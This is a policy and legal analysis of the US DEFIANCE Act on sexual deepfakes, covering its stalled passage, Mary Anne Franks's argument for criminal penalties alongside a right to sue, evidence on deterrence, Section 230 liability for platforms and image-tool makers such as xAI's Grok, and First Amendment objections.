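H.R. 3106 would have made it illegal to disclose, or threaten to disclose, a manipulated intimate image with intent to harass, annoy, threaten or alarm the person shown, or to do substantial harm to her finances or reputation. It would also have been illegal to do so with reckless disregard for whether the disclosure would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. A prosecutor could use this second ground without proving a hostile motive, which fits Franks's long-standing objection to intent requirements. Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill would also have extended the 2022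 right to sue to fabricated images.

Franks said that the DEFIANCE Act "helpfully captures a broader range of abusive conduct" than Morelle's bill, because it also reached people who produced, solicited or possessed forgeries. But she thought its lack of a criminal penalty would "severely limit" its value, and she recommended combining it with a criminal provision like Morelle's.

Another difference, which she did not discuss, is that the DEFIANCE Act does not mention threats. A man who threatens to post a fake he has not made would therefore face no claim under it. If he has made one, the victim could probably sue him for producing or possessing it with intent to disclose.

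H.R. 3106 did not become law, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has since created a federal criminal penalty. The DEFIANCE Act's right to sue would now accompany that penalty, which did not exist in 2024.

Franks and CCRI do not appear to have commented publicly on the 2025 or 2026 versions, though a brief statement could easily have gone unnoticed. Her podcast discussion with DiResta and colleagues in May 2025 was about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A year later the magazine The Politic quoted her in an article about deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, but GW Law's *Undressed by Algorithm* (2026) describes her comments as about Section 230. Her qualified welcome in March 2024 is therefore her only documented view of the bill, and it concerned an earlier text.

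### Two Senate votes and no House vote

Robertson (2024), reporting on the original bill for The Verge, expected it to face "an uphill battle". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to the bill in the Senate in June 2024, but the Senate passed it unanimously the following month. The House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

Durbin and Graham reintroduced the bill on 21 May 2025, two days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version the same day, now with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, as co-lead. Bill Sponsor's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) lists 12 original House sponsors, six from each party. Axios (2025) reported that advocates thought the bill was on a "gliding path". That September, Durbin tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His amendment,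 the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), reproduced the bill's main provisions. The attempt evidently failed, since the Senate was still considering the bill on its own the following January.

By then, people had been using Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual deepfakes, and thousands had spread on X, which Musk also owns. On 13 January 2026 Durbin asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, and no senator objected, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Senate took the bill out of the Judiciary Committee and passed it unchanged that day. Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) described the vote as a response to the uproar over Grok, and Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026) noted that members of Congress were among the targets of such images.

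The vote came when it did because of Grok, but the bill was not written with Grok in mind. The clearest defendant under the bill would be the user who asked Grok for the picture, since he solicited and received it. A suit against xAI would raise the same difficulties as Anna's suit against the app's maker. Some people sued without waiting for Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reported a class action against xAI in California later that month, while Canada, Japan and the EU were investigating Grok.

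On 22 January Ocasio-Cortez and Lee held a press conference with Paris Hilton, the businesswoman and television personality, and asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for a vote. Ocasio-Cortez said her conversations with him had been "positive and encouraging". The White House AI task force also heard from survivors that day. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *DEFIANCE Act Gains Momentum Following Press Conference* (2026) presents this as a sign of the administration's support, but the meeting alone is weak evidence of that.

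No vote followed. In July, Politico reported that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success before a possible presidential run in 2028. The left-leaning Raw Story, in *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), and the right-leaning Daily Wire repeated the report, but both relied on the same anonymous people working on the bill, who had reasons to pressure the leadership. The motive is plausible but unproven.

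Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" but acknowledged that his committee had no action planned. Lee said she had "growing concern" and that the question of who got the credit should not prevent a vote. The bill had nearly 60 House cosponsors by then.

Ocasio-Cortez blamed Jordan, whose committee has the House version, but Johnson could bring the Senate's bill straight to the floor. That bill is "held at the desk", which means the House has received it without sending it to a committee. If the House passed it unchanged, it would go to the president.

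Campaigners have therefore concentrated on Johnson. Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November and met him, according to TMZ's *Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2026). CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that an ex-boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, and that she says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are now online. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal to supporters, the digital rights group Fight for the Future calls this the last chance to pass the bill before the House breaks in December.

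As of 2 December the bill was still at the House desk, according to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page on Semblen, a site that tracks politicians' public positions. Semblen had found no current member of Congress on record against the bill. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as the 2024 bill did. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in both chambers, and the Senate would have to pass it a third time.

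## Franks's argument that a right to sue is not enough

Franks had doubted the value of lawsuits for more than a decade before she told Congress that a purely civil DEFIANCE Act would do much less than it could. Her working paper *Combating Non-Consensual Pornography* (2013) had a section on the "inadequacy" of civil claims, and Citron and Franks (2014) argued the point at length in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*.

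In her 2024 testimony, Franks gives three main reasons for wanting criminal penalties as well as a right to sue: people fear prison more than lawsuits, lawsuits come too late and cost too much, and platforms cannot use Section 230 as a defense against a federal criminal charge. The 2014 article adds that criminal law expresses society's condemnation. Citron and Franks say they share the concern about over-imprisonment, but consider it "at best a non sequitur" to reject a new crime because there are already too many crimes. That is fair, though critics of over-imprisonment also worry about who goes to prison, and schools have reported many deepfake cases among their pupils.

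Franks wanted victims to be able to sue, but she also wanted a criminal penalty, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act has since created. Her argument still matters because it implies that the DEFIANCE Act would prevent little abuse and repair only some of the damage.

### Deterrence

Franks's main evidence is the CCRI survey that she also cites on offenders' motives. Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017), in *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*, recruited 3,044 participants through Facebook advertisements between November 2016 and March 2017. They showed the advertisements to equal numbers of men and women and set a quota for each state, but they warn that the sample does not represent the whole country. In the survey, 159 people admitted knowingly sharing an explicit image without consent. The researchers asked them what might have stopped them, and they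 chose about five answers each on average.

| What might have stopped them | Number (of 159) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Having to register as a sex offender | 96 | 60% |
| Possible imprisonment | 88 | 55% |
| Knowing it was a federal felony | 82 | 52% |
| Knowing they could be sued | 74 | 47% |
| Knowing it was a minor federal offence | 73 | 46% |
| Knowing they could be fined | 72 | 45% |
| Knowing how much it would hurt the person | 64 | 40% |
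| Nothing | 20 | 13% |

Franks overstated the result when she told Congress that 60% of these people had said "harsh criminal penalties would have been the most effective deterrent". The 60% chose sex-offender registration, which a criminal law need not impose, and the researchers did not ask anyone to rank the answers. It is fairer to compare prison with a lawsuit. More people chose prison, as Franks would expect, but only 14 more. No more people chose a minor federal offence than chose a lawsuit. On these figures, the severity of the penalty seems to matter more than whether it is criminal or civil.

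Even these modest differences should be treated with caution, because people may not know what would have stopped them. The survey also covered real images, and the researchers finished it before the word "deepfake" existed. It missed anyone the law had already deterred, because the researchers put the question only to people who had gone ahead.

However, the question was a poor test of Franks's claim. She calls being sued a "remote and abstract possibility", and Citron and Franks wrote in 2014 that most offenders know they are unlikely to be sued. The respondents had to imagine knowing that they could be sued, which may have made lawsuits look more effective than they are.

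In *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (2016), which she quotes in a footnote to her testimony, Franks also admitted that solid evidence of deterrence "is hard to come by". She added that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and that most people are generally thought to "fear jail more than lawsuits".

The point about certainty also weakens her own argument, because prosecution can be unlikely too. After Holly Jacobs contacted a US senator's office, Florida prosecutors charged her former boyfriend with misdemeanour cyberstalking. Investigators traced one of the posts to his internet address, but he said someone had hacked him. The prosecutors then dropped the case because they could not justify a search warrant for a misdemeanour. Citron and Franks take this to show that existing criminal law was too weak, and a more serious charge might well have justified the warrant. But a more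 serious offence will not deter many people either if the police seldom investigate it. The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came 11 months after it was signed.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides some evidence on what happened when Congress passed that law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each site's deepfake sections with a mix of its other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake activity before the House vote of 28 April 2025. If the law had scared people off, deepfake posts should have fallen below the level the mix predicted.

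Posting mostly rose above the predicted level. One site had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted, and a 4chan board for sexual requests had about 3,300 more posts of all kinds. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from that board and found that 86% asked for a deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, often girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. On the third site, posts tagged "AI-generated" increased by about 100 a week, but those tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

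The data don't show that the law caused the increase. MrDeepFakes closed a week after the House vote, and its users may have moved to other sites, so activity there could rise even if the total fell. On the first site, the increase began in March, around the time British online safety duties took effect. Image tools were also improving quickly, which would raise the number of deepfakes relative to other pornography under any law. Most importantly, the data end before anyone had been convicted and before the takedown rule applied, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested the effect of passing a criminal law, not of enforcing one. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expected the threat of prison to work by itself.

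Interviews with offenders suggest one reason why the threat of prison might not deter people more than the threat of a lawsuit. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues spoke to ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and to 15 victims. Australia has criminalised this conduct. Some offenders wanted revenge on a former partner, but others were curious about the technology or wanted to make their friends laugh. They commonly denied that their images had done any harm. Someone who thinks he is playing a joke is unlikely to compare the risk of prison with the risk of a lawsuit.

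One man, who made fakes of his ex-partner for dating apps, did think about getting caught and avoided any pictures "that could be traced to me". Ten interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is, but his case fits Franks's remark about certainty. The prospect of being identified may matter more than what happens afterwards.

### What a lawsuit can repair

Franks told Congress that civil remedies can "at best mitigate, not prevent, the harm", because an image may never disappear once it is online. This is true, but a prison sentence does not delete the image either. If deterrence fails, a court order to remove the image may help the victim more than a conviction.

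Practical obstacles are a better reason to doubt that lawsuits are enough. Citron and Franks say that many victims lose their jobs because of the images and cannot pay their rent, let alone a lawyer. Few lawyers know this area of law. Plaintiffs usually have to sue under their real names, which can draw more attention to the pictures, and many defendants have no money to pay damages. Some victims do win, and one judge awarded $425,000 to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted her photographs on 23 adult websites with her contact details. But Citron and Franks think such cases are too rare to worry most offenders.

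The DEFIANCE Act's provisions on pseudonyms, fixed damages and legal fees would remove some of these obstacles. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696* (2024), Durbin told the Senate that the bill would give victims "a day in court". They could sue without a prosecutor's help and decide for themselves whether to settle.

A civil plaintiff also has less to prove than a prosecutor. She normally has to show only that her account is more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In *Aaron v. Ferrell*, the plaintiff won without a screenshot and with a witness who had a fraud conviction. Many prosecutors would have declined to bring a case on that evidence.

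A defendant who cannot pay damages cannot pay the victim's lawyer either, so the right to recover legal fees helps less than it seems to. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages will probably turn down such a case. A young defendant may earn more later, and creditors can often enforce a court judgment for many years, but that does little to help a victim find a lawyer now.

Anonymous offenders are even harder to sue. Law360's *With Online Revenge Porn, The Law Is Still Catching Up* describes a woman named Cooper whose lawyer had to subpoena Tumblr, Google and several internet providers to identify the people tormenting her. Her ex-boyfriend was an obvious suspect, so she had someone to sue at the start. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself on 4chan, where people can post anonymously, may have no idea whom to sue. If the police are willing, they can make the same enquiries at public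 expense.

A right to sue may also help less when a child made the deepfake. Durbin told the Senate that at least 22 students at an Illinois high school had learned in March 2024 that they appeared in deepfakes, including one made from a photograph of two girls at their prom. If a classmate made the pictures, the girls could probably sue him, but few teenagers could pay $150,000 in damages, and state laws differ on how much parents must pay. Federal criminal law may not help much either, because federal prosecutors rarely charge minors.

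Franks is therefore right that many victims would get little from a right to sue. It would be most useful against an adult whom the victim can identify and who has a salary or a house. Many former partners and colleagues fit that description, and busy prosecutors may well ignore them. Axios' *Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill* (2026) reported that sponsors and advocates see the DEFIANCE Act as a necessary next step after the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

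### Platforms and toolmakers

The case of Hunter Moore, who ran a notorious revenge porn site, illustrates Franks's point about Section 230. Federal prosecutors indicted him for conspiring to hack into people's accounts and steal their nude pictures. Citron and Franks note that prosecutors did not charge him with publishing the pictures, and that another operator could avoid a hacking charge by relying on pictures users sent in. Section 230 would then shield the site from almost everything except a federal charge of publishing the images, which was not a federal crime at the time.

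Such a criminal law now exists, but it does not expose every platform to prosecution. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant *knowingly* published the image, and an ordinary social network can usually deny that it did. The advantage Franks describes is therefore real, but it mostly concerns sites whose operators know what they are publishing. The DEFIANCE Act offers no equivalent because it leaves Section 230 unchanged.

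Senator Lummis had the opposite worry when she blocked the bill in June 2024. She supported its aim but called it "overly broad in scope". She thought it extended liability to platforms that "may unknowingly host this illicit content" and could overwhelm even well-meaning companies with frivolous lawsuits. She preferred a law aimed at "publishers and knowing distributors", such as a bill by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

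Durbin replied that the bill put no liability on technology platforms and required a defendant to have known of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent. The current text supports him on the main point. A defendant must act knowingly, so a platform that unknowingly hosts a forgery has not broken the law, whether or not Section 230 applies. Lummis could fairly say that companies would still have to pay lawyers to get weak cases dismissed. But her preferred alternative, apparently the bill that became the TAKE IT DOWN Act, ended up with a 48-hour removal rule that burdens platforms far more directly.

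The industry did not share her reading either. SIIA's *Federal Legislation on Intimate Image Deepfakes* (2024), a letter from three technology trade groups two weeks later, backed the DEFIANCE Act and praised the pending bills for "maintaining the shield that Section 230 provides". The groups would have had reason to object if the DEFIANCE Act had exposed their members to liability. They did ask for clearer limits on platform liability in H.R. 3106, the bill that Franks preferred.

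The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, endorsed the DEFIANCE Act on 3 June. It saw the bill's focus on "creators and distributors" as a strength because it considered this the most direct way to deal with the harm. Franks would regard the same focus as incomplete, since it leaves alone the companies that make the abuse easy. The two positions are compatible, because a bill can target individual offenders well and still do little about the companies that supply them.

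Durbin's assurance is too broad when applied to companies that make image tools. Section 230 protects companies from liability for information from "another information content provider". A user who uploads a fake is plainly the provider. When a company's own model generates the fake, the victim can argue that the company helped to create it and so loses the protection. The company would answer that the user chose the subject and typed the request, and it is unclear which argument would win.

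Even without Section 230, a plaintiff would have to prove what the company knew. That is harder against the maker of a general chatbot than against the maker of a nudify app, because the chatbot's maker could say it prohibits such pictures and knew nothing about hers. That defence would be weaker if the company had received thousands of complaints and changed nothing, but the bill does not specify whether general knowledge of misuse is enough. Flynn and colleagues recommend regulating the tools, and the searches and advertisements that lead people to them, which would avoid the need to prove what a company knew about each picture.

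### Free speech and fabricated images

Both a criminal law and a right to sue must satisfy the First Amendment. Neither can be defended on the ground that a deepfake reveals a private photograph, so Franks compares deepfakes to fraud and defamation instead. She told Congress that bans on impersonation, counterfeiting and forgery have never raised serious constitutional objections.

The comparison works well for a fake that people take to be real. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so the government cannot punish a statement merely because it is false. But the justices distinguished that law from laws against fraud and defamation, which cover lies that injure someone. A realistic fake sexual video of a woman, passed off as genuine, clearly injures her.

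The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the bill could survive even if courts applied their most demanding test. It called the problem "uniquely compelling" and said the bill was narrow because the defendant must act knowingly and be at least reckless about the lack of consent. It cited *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that recklessness was enough to punish threats. The group's endorsement carries some weight because a free-speech group has little reason to overstate the constitutional case for restricting speech.

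Fakes labelled as fake are a harder case. Civil libertarians usually propose answering harmful speech with more speech, such as a correction. In *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, Franks and Waldman (2019) argue that this does not work for deepfakes, because a woman cannot debate a realistic picture of herself having sex any more than she can debate the publication of her home address. They add that fear of such images drives women and minorities out of public discussion, so leaving deepfakes alone also reduces speech.

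A labelled deepfake tests this argument well because viewers get the correction along with the picture. If the woman is still humiliated, as Franks says victims report, more speech has not cured the harm. But a labelled picture may not be the "deliberately deceptive speech" that Franks and Waldman object to, in which case the argument against it rests on dignity.

American courts are wary of that argument. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a pornographic magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not recover damages for emotional distress, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Someone who posts a deepfake marked "AI" could similarly argue that no reasonable viewer would think it was real.

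There are good replies. Falwell was a public figure, the advertisement was a written joke, and the DEFIANCE Act has an exception for matters of public concern. A photorealistic image of a private woman's body has little in common with political satire, and a court could reasonably treat it as closer to an invasion of privacy. The labels clause would probably be upheld in a case about a colleague or a former girlfriend. A crude but realistic satire of a senator, clearly marked as fake, would be a much harder case.

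Franks and Waldman also answer the objection that governments use speech laws against minorities. They compare rejecting such laws for this reason to refusing to criminalise rape because the criminal law has a history of subjugating women. The comparison shows that past abuse is not enough reason to reject a law, but it does not show that a new law would be safe from abuse. Franks later feared that the FTC would turn the takedown rule against the administration's enemies. A right to sue carries less of this risk because no official decides whom to pursue, although rich plaintiffs can use lawsuits to intimidate people.

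The bill is most open to challenge where it imposes liability for making an image that the maker never meant to share. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his own home. A defendant could argue that a picture made for himself is little more than a fantasy on a screen. The Center for Democracy & Technology's endorsement does not clearly support this provision, because its letter describes liability for producing a forgery only "with intent to disclose it".

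The current bill tries to answer the objection by adding a condition about likely harm to the woman. A file that nobody else ever learns about seems unlikely to meet that condition. The clause makes more sense if a man creates a fake and shows it only to the woman in it, to frighten her. The harm to her would be obvious, and without the clause he might claim that he had never disclosed the fake to anyone else. If a court still found the clause unconstitutional, it could probably strike it and leave the liability for sharing in place.
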